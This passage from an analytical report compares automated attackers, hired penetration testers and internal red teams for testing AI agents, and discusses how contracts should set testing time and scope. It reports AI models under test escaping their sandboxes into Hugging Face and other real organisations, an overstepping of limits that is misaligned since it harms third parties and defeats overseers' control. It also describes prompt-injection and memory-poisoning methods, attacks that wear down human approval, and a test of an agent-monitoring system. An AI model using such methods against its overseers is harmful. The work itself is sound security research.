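| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% after 200 | 0% |
| Mythos Preview, Agent Red Teaming benchmark | 0.1% | Near zero after 100 | 10% |

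An attacker who made 100 attempts against Opus 4.5 would have succeeded about twice as often as one who stopped after ten. At one attempt a minute, a person would need 67 hours to make 100 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, which is more than many short contracts allow, while software could do it overnight.

The curve also rose much more slowly than the values in the last column of the table, because some targets withstood all 100 attempts, as some did in CAISI's repeated tests. The curve can't show whether more attempts would break them.

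A low curve shows only how well the agent resists the attacker that produced it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had worked on Claude Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent would meet, the 95% upper bound on the same attacker's success rate would be 2.3%. A different attacker could do far better, as Gray Swan's more heavily trained attacker did against Opus 5 in coding.

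The setting also matters. WorkOS attributes the gap between the two results for Opus 4.6 to the actions available to the agent. That may explain part of the gap, but the coding tasks may also have resembled Anthropic's safety training, as Dziemian and colleagues suspected of their own tasks. Either way, a good score in coding doesn't show that an agent working through a graphical interface would resist attacks.

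### Ten professionals and several AI agents on one network

Repeated-attempt curves don't show how software compares with hired testers. The most direct comparison involved attacks on ordinary computer networks rather than on an AI agent. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and human professionals attack a university's live computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines.

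The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked each to work at least ten hours over four days of access. They also ran six existing AI agents and a new one of their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a separate module checks findings before submission. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours in each of two configurations, but the comparison counts only the first ten hours. The professionals and the agents all started with a student's level of access. The scoring rewarded severe or technically complex flaws to discourage testers from just collecting easy ones.

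| Tester | Reports | Valid reports | Rank among the 15 listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals | 3 to 13 each, 71 in all | 3 to 13 each, 69 in all | 1st to 13th |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 2nd |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 7th |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 11th |
| CyAgent, two versions | 7 and 5 | 4 each | 14th and 15th |

The better ARTEMIS configuration therefore outscored nine of the ten professionals, although it found nine valid flaws and two professionals found 13 each. It cost $59 an hour to run, about what a professional earns, while the cheaper configuration cost $18 an hour. The other agents did much worse. Codex stopped within 20 minutes, two agents refused the task, and another never got past exploring the network.

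Seven of the 22 reports from the ARTEMIS software were invalid, compared with two of the professionals' 71. In one case, ARTEMIS treated a web server's standard success message as proof that a default password had worked, when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

The professionals overlapped surprisingly little. They found 49 different flaws, but only two of these turned up in most people's reports. Eight people found one of those two and six found the other, which leaves 55 valid reports for the remaining 47 flaws. At least 39 flaws must therefore have had a single finder. By the Good–Turing method, the next valid report from a similar tester would have at least a

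39 / 69 = 57%

chance of being new. Chao1 gives a minimum of about 95 flaws that nobody found. If staff patched some flaws before other participants could find them, both estimates are too high. But ten professionals with ten hours each probably left a great deal undiscovered, so an automated attacker could be useful even if it were no better than one more person.

ARTEMIS did get into a server that none of the people could. Six people broke into a server through its modern web interface, but nobody got into an older one with the same flaw because their browsers rejected its outdated encryption. Both configurations of ARTEMIS got in from the command line. People did better on a Windows machine, which eight of them worked out how to control through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS struggled with the interface, reported minor flaws nearby and missed the serious one.

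For chained failures, a difference between how the professionals and ARTEMIS worked may matter more. When the best professionals found a way in, they tended to use it to get further, while ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on. ARTEMIS was better at following many leads at once, with up to eight models working in parallel. One of the best-scoring professionals, by contrast, noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

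Lin and colleagues also gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them in at least one trial. They concluded that its main weakness was in recognising promising patterns rather than in carrying out attacks. A human tester could supply such hints.

The study had too few participants for a reliable ranking, and its ten hours of testing were much shorter than the usual week or two. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Several of the researchers worked for Gray Swan, which sells an automated attacker, so they had some interest in software doing well.

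### How far the software has come

Those agents used models from 2025, and the technology has since advanced. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, May 2025) provides an earlier baseline. Its tests use 40 flaws from 25 software systems that had earned bounties of between $10 and $30,485. Five AI agents, given the details of each flaw, exploited between 32.5% and 67.5% of them, depending on the agent. Finding a flaw without such details is a separate and usually harder task.

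Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox by April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic reported in its system card for Fable 5.1 that the related model Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cybersecurity tests. XBOW's six-day chain in Chrome shows that AI-assisted attackers can also link flaws together. These results are on ordinary software, but a chain through an AI agent may include an ordinary software flaw, as CAISI's did.

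A dispute in October 2026 shows how fast automated attackers can work and how misleading a reported time can be. Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, attacked Anthropic under Anthropic's bug bounty. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to sensitive information, including salaries, meeting transcripts and internal messages. The agents got in through flaws in other companies' business software. They were attacking ordinary business systems, not an AI agent.

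Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but not users' conversations, source code or model weights. It also said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting, reports that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day.

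The companies disagreed about what the break-in meant. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for every American company. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Both companies had reputations to protect, but Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, also thought the problem was real after reviewing the draft report for the Post. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

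A company planning a short test can learn as much from the days of failed attempts as from the 12 hours that succeeded. A contract limited to Anthropic's own software might have ended with nothing to report, but the agents found a way in soon after the starting point changed. If Cathedral's researchers chose the new starting point themselves, the agents' speed was partly due to a human decision.

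### What the scorer doesn't recognise

An automated attacker can make many more attempts than a person, which should help with chains. The three-step chain in the earlier arithmetic needed about 1,500 tries for a 78% chance of success when the tester couldn't see the separate steps. If each try takes ten minutes, one person would need 250 hours, but software running 50 copies of the agent at once would need five.

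This advantage shrinks quickly as chains get longer. A five-step chain with the same odds would take about 150,000 tries, or about three weeks for the 50 copies. As with a human tester, the search becomes much easier if the scorer gives credit for each completed step. OpenAI's simulator helps its attacker in a similar way by returning the whole record of what the agent did.

But someone has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Suppose the scorer for the office agent checks only whether the agent sends data to an outsider before it finishes the current request. An attack that saves a false rule about a supplier would score zero, since its harm comes weeks later and involves no outgoing data. Reinforcement learning would then train the attacker away from the kind of attack the company most needs to find.

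A scorer can also reward failed attacks. If it counted a failed login as successful, as ARTEMIS did, an attacker trained on its scores would learn to produce more failed logins. Even an accurate scorer can reward the same trick thousands of times, as happened with the two automated tools Zorz described. Scoring an attack lower when it resembles earlier ones would help, but the scorer would then need a rule for when two attacks are the same.

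The test environment also limits what automated attacks can find. If the simulated office has no second employee with permission to approve code, no number of attempts will reveal the chained failure. A vendor that advertises a million automated attacks therefore says little about coverage unless it also describes the environment and the scorer.

### Do the same models miss the same things?

Repeated runs may also share blind spots. In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, Sprague (2026) argues that running one model a hundred times produces variations of one kind of attack. If everyone relies on the same few models, they will all miss the same flaws, and capable attackers will look for those. Sprague also warns that a model that reviews its own code provides no independent check.

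A simple example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a given model has a 20% chance of being able to recognise a particular failure at all, and that a model which can recognise it finds it in half its runs. Ten runs of one model would find the failure with a probability of

0.2 × (1 − 0.5^10) = 20%.

Two runs each of five independent models would find it with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.75)^5 = 56%.

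Both plans use ten runs. Real models share much of their training data, so switching between them would probably help less than this.

Sprague runs HackerOne, which makes money from the work of human bug hunters, and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The article's main evidence is that bug hunters earned more than $47 million through HackerOne's bounty platform in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier. Many of them now use AI, so the increase shows demand for people and their tools together and can't show how much people find that models would miss.

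The university test partly supports the argument, since both configurations of ARTEMIS missed the same serious flaw even though they used different models. But they missed it because both had difficulty with graphical interfaces, which newer agents may not have. The ten professionals also shared a limitation, because they all depended on browsers that could not open the older server. Variety in tools may therefore matter as much as variety in testers, and a company that combines people with software gets some variety in each.

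### What is left for people

Companies with good automated attackers still use people. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic runs expert human red teaming and enters outside contests, in addition to using its own adaptive attacker, which combines known techniques. People also have to check what the software reports, especially now that AI-written reports have flooded some bug bounty programs. Sprague reports that companies on HackerOne cut the time to fix critical flaws by about 70% in a year, but their backlogs grew because new findings came in even faster.

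Someone also has to keep an automated attacker within its permitted targets. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model under test had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. Lin and colleagues had a researcher watch their agents throughout, with the power to stop them, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. This supervision takes up some of the time that automation saves.

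The most valuable human work probably comes before the software starts. A tester could spend the first days of a contract tracing which documents the office agent reads, what it remembers and whose permissions it uses. If the tester found that a stranger's document can change the agent's memory, they could write a scorer that checks for false rules and build a simulated engineer who later asks for a release. Software could then try thousands of versions of the document, and the tester could examine the ones that nearly worked.

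The company could keep running this search after the contract ended, which would make the short engagement more useful than its list of findings alone. But if the company later let the agent pay invoices, the scorer would still check only for bad code changes until someone updated it to cover payments.

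## How do outside testers compare with a standing internal team?

After contractors leave, employees usually have to update the contractors' scorer, check the fixes and attack the next version of the agent. A company with an internal red team may wonder what outsiders would add, and a company without one may wonder whether regular short tests could take its place.

No published study seems to have given an internal team and outside testers equal access and time to attack the same AI agent. The best direct evidence comes from web browsers, where employees and outsiders have reported flaws in the same code for years.

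### 31,000 reports about two browsers

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* covers 25,358 valid security reports about Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 about Firefox from 2012 to 2022. Of the Chromium reports, 13,137 came from Google's staff and tools and 12,221 came from outsiders. Of the Firefox reports, 4,229 were internal and 1,837 were external.

The researchers had to work out which reports came from outsiders. For Chromium, they started with each reporter's email address, then read the comments, because Google's staff sometimes filed reports that outsiders had sent them privately. They identified the actual reporter for 98% of the external reports. For Firefox, they used the tags that Mozilla puts on outside reports and bounties, then found about 650 more reports that looked internal but had come from outsiders. The researchers also counted reports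 from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated testing tool, as internal, so some of the differences between internal and external reports may be differences between software and people.

| | Internal reports | External reports | Flaws that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium: share affecting stable releases | 50.1% | 78.9% | 100% |
| Firefox: share affecting stable releases | 45.9% | 57.8% | 88.9% |
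| Chromium: most common weakness | Access outside a block of memory | Use of memory already released | Access outside a block of memory |
| Firefox: most common component | JavaScript compiler | Core web page code | XPConnect, which links JavaScript to the browser's own code |

Ordinary people use stable releases, while mainly testers and bug hunters use development releases. Internal and external reports differed statistically significantly in the releases, components, weaknesses, severity levels and programming languages involved. With this many reports, even small differences would be significant, but some of these were large.

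The difference in severity is less clear. The researchers write that critical flaws came more often from outsiders, but about 26% of external Firefox reports were critical, almost the same share as among all Firefox reports with a severity rating.

Neither external nor internal reports closely matched the flaws that attackers exploited. The researchers identified 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. Of the exploited Firefox flaws, 62.5% were critical, more than twice the share among external reports. Attackers exploited XPConnect more often than any other Firefox component, but outsiders seldom reported flaws in it. The researchers warn that such a small sample of exploited flaws may not be representative.

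In the table, external reports look more like attackers' choices than internal reports do, since more of them affect stable releases and attackers have little reason to target a version that hardly anyone uses. That doesn't mean outsiders protected users better, because when employees remove a flaw during development, attackers never get the chance to exploit it in a stable release.

The researchers argue that a report's value depends on how likely an attacker would otherwise have been to exploit the flaw before someone friendly reported it. Suppose one flaw could cost a company $1 million, but the company's own team would find it within days, leaving a 1% chance that an attacker exploits it first. An outsider who reports it saves the company $10,000 on average. Another flaw could cost only $100,000, but no employee would think to look for it, leaving a 30% chance that an attacker exploits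 it. Reporting that one saves $30,000 on average. A company with a good internal team should therefore judge outsiders by what they add to the team's findings rather than by how many flaws they report.

### Quick rediscoveries, then a long wait

The researchers removed repeat reports by the same person, then estimated the chance that someone else would rediscover an unpatched flaw on each day after the first report. The chance fell steeply in the first few days and then levelled off into a long tail. They concluded that people find a limited pool of flaws quickly, while others can stay hidden for a long time.

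In the tail, discovery was close to "memoryless", meaning that the chance of finding a flaw in the next week hardly depended on how long it had gone unnoticed. This favours a team that keeps searching. Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of being found in any week of testing. A two-week engagement would have a 2% chance of finding it, and a team that worked all year would have a 41% chance. To match that in two weeks, outsiders would need a 23% chance per week. They might reach that rate if they knew a technique the employees didn't, but probably not if they were repeating the same kind of search.

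The easiest flaws seem to disappear during development. In Chromium, people rediscovered 8.63% of flaws in stable releases and 4.26% of those in development releases. But the stable flaws stayed open for 81 days on average, compared with 12 for development flaws, so a development flaw was about three times as likely to be rediscovered per day that it stayed open. Its daily rate was higher even though only 198 outsiders reported development flaws, compared with 1,297 for stable releases. In Firefox, the daily rates were almost equal, again with fewer outsiders reporting development flaws. These daily rates are crude because rediscoveries cluster early, but they fit the researchers' conclusion that flaws in stable releases are harder to find.

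The researchers recommend encouraging outsiders to test development releases, so they find the easy flaws before users are exposed to them. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be letting outsiders attack it before launch, as Perplexity did with Comet.

Browser data are an imperfect guide to short tests of agents. Chromium and Firefox are open-source, so outsiders can read the same code as employees, whereas outside testers of an agent may see only a chat window. The browser data therefore probably understate how much employees gain from their access. Bug hunters also came and went freely for more than a decade, and nobody recorded their hours, so we can't tell from the data what five of them would have found in two weeks. Browser flaws are also mostly mistakes in code, while an agent can fail through a chain of steps in which every component works as designed.

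### What Microsoft's standing team has found

Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024, or about one operation every two and a half weeks. The team was permanent, but it may have spent no longer on many of these products than a contractor would have.

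The team kept its experience and tools from one operation to the next. It built PyRIT, a free program that generates and scores attacks, because there were too many products to test entirely by hand. It also learned to start with the harm an attacker might want to cause, rather than a list of attacks, and work backwards through the system. In one operation, the testers got an application to reveal its internal functions, used a hidden instruction to make it write a script that called them, and then ran the script to extract private data. Testing the model alone would probably have missed this chain of failures.

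Internal red teams don't necessarily control what happens to their findings. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes. But the company can repeat the process, as it did over several rounds with its Phi-3 language models. Retesting matters because a fix may create a new weakness, which a contractor who has already left won't find.

A standing team can also check its earlier predictions against later evidence and correct them. In April 2025 Microsoft's red team published a list of ways it expected agents to fail, based largely on interviews and threat models. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revises that list after a year of attacks on deployed agents, which confirmed some predictions, refuted others and revealed failures the team had not anticipated. It adds seven categories, including attacks through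 what an agent sees on a screen and false claims of authority between agents.

The testers most consistently exploited human approval, the step at which an agent asks a person before it acts. Some wore people down with repeated requests, and others split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need review. In several engagements, they built complete attack chains that started with outside material and needed no human action after someone had started the agent. They also often combined hidden instructions with memory poisoning, because one successful injection could affect many later sessions.

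For the office agent, requiring an engineer to approve code changes might therefore not stop the chained failure, because the engineer might approve ten harmless-looking changes that together do the damage. An outsider who tests the approval step once, with an obviously dangerous change, would conclude that it works.

Microsoft describes these failures as frequent but gives no rates, and it doesn't compare its own testers with outsiders. The account is good evidence that a standing team can find chains in agents, but not that outsiders would have missed them.

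### Why Google kept attacking Gemini

Google DeepMind's experience shows why retesting takes more than a list of old attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's testers found their first successful injections by hand but soon couldn't keep up with new versions of the model. They built automated attackers that run continuously against past, current and future versions, much as OpenAI did for Atlas. The attackers try to make Gemini send a user's private data, such as a passport number, to a stranger.

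The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks, then tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. A contractor who returned only to rerun the old attacks would have reported a fivefold drop in the success rate.

The researchers also used three automated methods to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, aiming to steal a passport number through an email or a calendar entry. They tested the model without external safeguards. The table gives the success rate of each method's best attack, with the rate for Gemini 2.0 in brackets.

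| Method | What the attacker can see | Email | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search through rewritten attacks | The model's output | 53.6% (99.8%) | 94.6% (100%) |
| One model writes attacks and another criticises them | Also the probability of success | 40.8% (66.2%) | 59.6% (96.8%) |
| Random text added piece by piece | Also the probability of success | 4.2% (74.8%) | 0% (98.6%) |

The training cut the success rate by 47 percentage points on average across the six comparisons, but the best calendar attack still worked almost every time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's security if they had relied on the old attacks.

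The most successful method needed the least access, using only the model's output, and took about 2,000 queries to develop its best attack in each scenario. Outsiders could have done the same if Google had given them a realistic test copy and a way to score results automatically. The internal team's advantage was that it could repeat the work for every version and try out fixes. For example, the success rate of the strongest calendar attack fell from 94.6% to 6.2% when the researchers added a warning after the outside text not to reveal private information.

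Google uses both internal and outside testers. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a single catalogue of attacks on the AI features in products such as Gmail and Docs, drawn from internal testers, automated attackers, bug bounties and published research. Google also holds live hacking events where invited outsiders attack features before release. Staff reproduce each new attack, check whether it is a duplicate and assign it to someone to fix. They then generate variants of the attack, which they use to retrain and test the defences.

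This arrangement makes short outside tests more valuable, because a finding from a three-day event can become a test that Google runs on every later version. Gavish doesn't report how many attacks came from each source. If Google published those numbers and the hours each group spent, they would be some of the best evidence yet on how employees and outsiders compare.

### What outsiders have to learn, and what they already know

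Employees start with knowledge that an outsider may need days to acquire. They can read the source code and design documents, ask the person who built the memory system how it works, and look up which attacks succeeded last year. But they may have worked on only a few agents, while an experienced contractor may have attacked dozens.

The browser researchers cite *Hackers vs. Testers* (Votipka, Stevens and colleagues, 2018), a study of 25 internal testers and outside bug hunters. It reports key differences in how the two groups find flaws and develop their skills, and in the challenges they face.

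In *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), an interview study of professional security testers, many described exploring a system by intuition. They formed a picture of how the software should behave, then looked for actions that might make it behave differently. They attributed this intuition partly to experience from hacking contests, earlier jobs for the same client or industry, and building similar software. An outsider may therefore recognise a dangerous connection that is new to the employees, much as Rehberger found the same patterns in agents from one company after another.

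The study also notes that finding one flaw often leads to others in the same area, because testers then pay more attention to it. This favours a standing team when a discovery comes late. A contractor who finds a way into the office agent's memory on the last afternoon can only write it up, while an employee can spend the next month investigating what else that access makes possible.

Outside testers can sometimes learn from the agent itself what an internal team already knows. In many of the most damaging attack chains that Microsoft describes, the testers first got the agent to reveal details such as its tools, its memory or the rules for when it asks for approval, often just by asking. An agent that reveals this much gives outside testers an easy substitute for design documents, but it helps attackers in the same way.

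### Who can be trusted to report bad news?

Employees may share the assumptions of the agent's builders, and so not think to test them. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that internal red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who look for failures people like them can imagine. Under pressure to launch, they also have little reason to bring in other experts, such as clinicians.

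This is a good argument for varied testers, but a weaker one for hiring a security firm, whose staff may have much the same background. An internal team can also bring in specialists, as Microsoft's red team did when it couldn't judge a model's answers on subjects such as medicine.

The paper also objects that testing before release is intermittent while attacks are continuous. It cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. But this objection applies at least as strongly to short outside tests. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), which makes a similar complaint about red teaming in general, proposes turning each discovery into a test that developers can repeat, so that they can compare results across versions. An internal team is well placed to do that.

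Pressure from colleagues is harder to avoid. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did or worked closely with red teaming of generative AI, and concluded that resistance and inertia within organisations made the work less effective. Most interviewees dealt with harmful content rather than hijacked agents, so the details may differ, but a team that could delay an agent's launch would probably face similar resistance.

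A permanent team may also remember less than one would expect. More than half of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had less than a year's experience of red teaming, though some of them were contractors or academics. The researchers also cite earlier work on responsible AI that found reorganisations disrupted teams' memory and working relationships. If a company's red team has just replaced most of its members, a contractor who has tested the agent three times might know its past failures better.

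*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that the public and other outsiders don't regard internal audits of AI as credible and independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. Independent third-party audits are meant to solve this. But contracted red teamers are only partly independent, since the company chooses them, pays them, sets their scope and may keep their report private. They may also soften their conclusions in the hope of being hired again. A private report can still help engineers a great deal, but it gives customers little reason to trust the agent.

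### Outsiders with employees' access

Outsiders usually know a system less well than employees do, but a company can give independent testers the same access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for doing this at the leading AI developers. Assessors would normally work in the company's offices, where they could examine internal systems, read documents and question staff. According to the paper, this would let assessors follow up unexpected findings and judge risks that can't be assessed by prompting a model from outside.

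The first such assessment took place in March 2026. One person from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. So a short engagement can add to the work of a capable company's own staff, at least when the tester has good access. We can't tell from one successful pilot how often this would happen, or whether the tester succeeded because of independence, particular skills or simply three weeks of undivided attention.

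A second assessment shows that being on site doesn't guarantee enough access. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

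Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that embedded assessors may come across a company's trade secrets, that their findings could cause it legal or reputational trouble, and that helping them takes up employees' time. They suggest vetting and supervising the assessors, restricting what they can take off site, and agreeing in advance on what they may publish. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessments.

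An ordinary company with an office agent could apply the same idea much more simply by giving a contractor a staff account, the design documents and an engineer to answer questions. That would remove much of the employees' knowledge advantage without requiring the contractor to share their assumptions.

### How a company could run its own comparison

A company could compare employees and outsiders by planting the same failures in four copies of its agent and giving each copy to a different team for the same number of hours. The teams would be employees with the design documents, employees without them, outsiders with them, and outsiders without them.

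Suppose each copy contains ten planted chains. The employees find six with the documents and three without them, while the outsiders find five with them and one without. Access to the documents would then matter more than who employs the testers, since the documents add three or four chains and being an employee adds only one or two. The company should also check which chains each team found. If both employee teams had missed three of the outsiders' five, the outsiders would be well worth hiring despite their lower total.

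The employees would have to come from another product's team, because anyone who had worked on the agent would already know much of what the documents contain. Four small teams would also be too few for a firm conclusion, as one exceptional tester could change the result.

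## How much time, access and repeat testing do rules and contracts ask for?

Two sets of European rules specify how much time testers should get, one for developers of the most capable AI models and the other for large financial firms. Neither sets a minimum for an ordinary company with an office agent, but the reasons behind the specified times are useful to anyone drawing up a contract.

### Twenty business days for AI models

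The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Under the code, evaluators should have enough time to design or adapt a test, debug it, run it and analyse the results. For most risks and methods, it gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period. A developer could therefore justify less time for a simple test, and should allow more for an unfamiliar one. The standard applies to both the developer's own evaluators and independent ones.

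The 20 days are a length of time, not an amount of work, so they could involve one evaluator or ten. The code is also voluntary, as its chairs explain in a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. CSET thinks the code may still influence what people expect of AI developers worldwide.

A bigger limitation for agents is that the code covers models, not the systems that companies build with them. Under the code, developers should consider the surrounding software as far as they can foresee it. But the four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An attack in which a stranger uses an office agent to slip a change into one company's source code doesn't clearly fall under any of them.

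The code is more detailed about access. Where appropriate, evaluators should get the model's written reasoning, its system prompt, past test results and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should get engineering help to spot software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Tests should give the model tools similar to those it will have in use. Developers must bring in independent evaluators unless they have already assessed a model that is about as safe, or they searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified.

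### Why finance chose twelve weeks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires large banks and some other financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets a minimum of 12 weeks for the active phase. According to its preamble, testers need that long to carry out every stage of an attack, from studying the target to breaking in and moving towards more valuable systems, and to reach the objectives agreed in advance, called "flags". The figure is based on experience with TIBER-EU, an existing European framework for such tests. The regulation gives no data on what shorter tests had missed.

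The regulation contrasts these exercises with conventional penetration tests, which often examine one system in isolation. CSET criticized AI red teaming for the same narrow focus.

Twelve weeks contain 60 working days, three times the AI code's example. A financial firm must test at least three attack scenarios in that time, which leaves about 20 working days for each if testers run them one after another. An outside team must have at least a manager and two testers. If all three worked full time, they would spend 180 person-days on the active phase, though the regulation sets only the phase's length. Preparation can take six months, gathering intelligence about likely attackers typically takes four weeks, and reports and replays can take another ten weeks. With the twelve-week active phase, the whole exercise can last about a year.

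Part of the case for 12 weeks doesn't apply to agents. Financial firms' testers attack live systems without the defending staff knowing about the test, so they presumably have to move slowly to avoid notice. Someone attacking a private copy of the office agent doesn't have to avoid detection and can start again whenever something breaks.

The need to complete every phase does apply to the office agent. If the release that triggers its chained failure comes at random, once every 30 days on average, testers who plant the false rule on the first day have a 61% chance of seeing such a release within four weeks and 94% within 12 weeks.

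Financial-sector tests also save time in a way that AI contracts could copy. When testers get stuck and have no reasonable alternative, the few employees who know about the test can give them a "leg-up", meaning information or access that lets them move to the next step. Suppose an attack has three stages and testers have an even chance of getting through each one in the time available. Without help, they would reach the third stage in only one test out of four, but with leg-ups they would always get to try it.

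For the office agent, the company could plant the false rule itself if the testers had not done so by the fifth day. The final report would have to identify that step as a leg-up. Otherwise, readers might think the testers had completed the whole chain themselves, or dismiss a dangerous last step because the company had helped with the first.

### What AI companies disclose

Published figures for tests of AI systems are scattered and use different units.

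| Test | What the testers examined | Time disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Safety mechanisms of ChatGPT Agent | 40 hours |
| Trajectory Labs for Anthropic | Misuse of Claude Fable 5.1 for cyberattacks | About 74 hours |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | Six days on site |
| METR at Anthropic | Monitoring of Anthropic's internal agents | Three weeks, one person |
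| UK AI Security Institute with OpenAI | Safeguards against biological misuse | May to August 2025 |
| OpenAI's public red-teaming contest | Entries chosen by participants | 5 to 26 August 2025 |

In eight-hour days, 40 hours is five tester-days and 74 hours is about nine. Either figure is compatible with the code's 20 days, because a few dozen hours of attacks could be part of a month of preparation and analysis. The four months of work with the UK institute could have involved a full-time team or an occasional day of testing. A useful disclosure would give the calendar period, the number of testers and the hours they spent attacking.

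Assessing results takes time too. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported that participants in OpenAI's contest had about three weeks to submit entries and the judges had another 16 days to assess them. A company that plans to test until the day before launch leaves no time to interpret the results or fix the problems they reveal.

The EU's AI Office may already have better, unpublished figures. Developers who follow the code must tell the office what access and resources they gave internal and external evaluators, or have the external evaluators report this directly. The summaries developers publish need only describe the results and safeguards in broad terms. If the office released anonymous totals, outsiders could check whether 20 days is normal, generous or rare.

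### Contract terms that change what testers can find

Giving testers system documents and logs is the cheapest way to effectively lengthen a test. In a ten-day contract, documents that cut the time a team needs to learn the system from six days to two would double the time left for searching, from four days to eight, without raising the price. Logs let testers see their progress, which makes attack chains much easier to find.

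Testers can reproduce some chains, including the office agent's, only with the right accounts and memory setup. Promising "a realistic test environment" doesn't specify either, so the contract should list the accounts, what each can do, how often the memory is reset and whether testers can restore an earlier copy.

The contract should also specify when safeguards are on during testing. If a filter stops 95% of malicious emails and an agent obeys 20% of those that get through, 1% of attempts succeed, and testers who make 100 attempts have a 63% chance of seeing at least one success. With the filter off, they would expect 20 successes. A company should pay for some testing of both kinds, because testing with the filter on measures the product's current risk, while testing with it off shows what would happen if an attacker learned to evade it.

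Switching off safeguards to test an agent's own ability to attack can be dangerous. In an account of incidents during outside tests of its models, OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the filters for cyberattacks to measure the models' underlying ability in conditions closer to a real attack. In another test, by the security firm Irregular, a configuration mistake gave the models internet access they were not supposed to have. Contracts for such tests therefore need to specify who checks the boundaries and who can stop the test.

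### What the Hacktron case shows about scope

Permission to combine flaws can matter more than any of these terms. In July 2026, the security company Hacktron broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how Hacktron's researchers combined two critical flaws, one in image-handling software behind OpenAI's public discussion forum and the other in its login system. The accounts gave access to OpenAI's internal code through Codex, the company's coding agent.

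Testers contracted to examine only the forum might have reported a bad image library, and testers limited to Codex might have found nothing, because the agent used access that the employee really had. As in the office agent's failure, the serious harm depended on an outsider reaching an agent that held someone else's permissions.

The researchers used an employee's Codex to open a proposed change in OpenAI's main code repository, which proved they had access without doing much damage or requiring them to read anything sensitive. A contract could name a harmless final step like this as a flag, allow testers to combine any flaws that lead to it, and require them to stop there.

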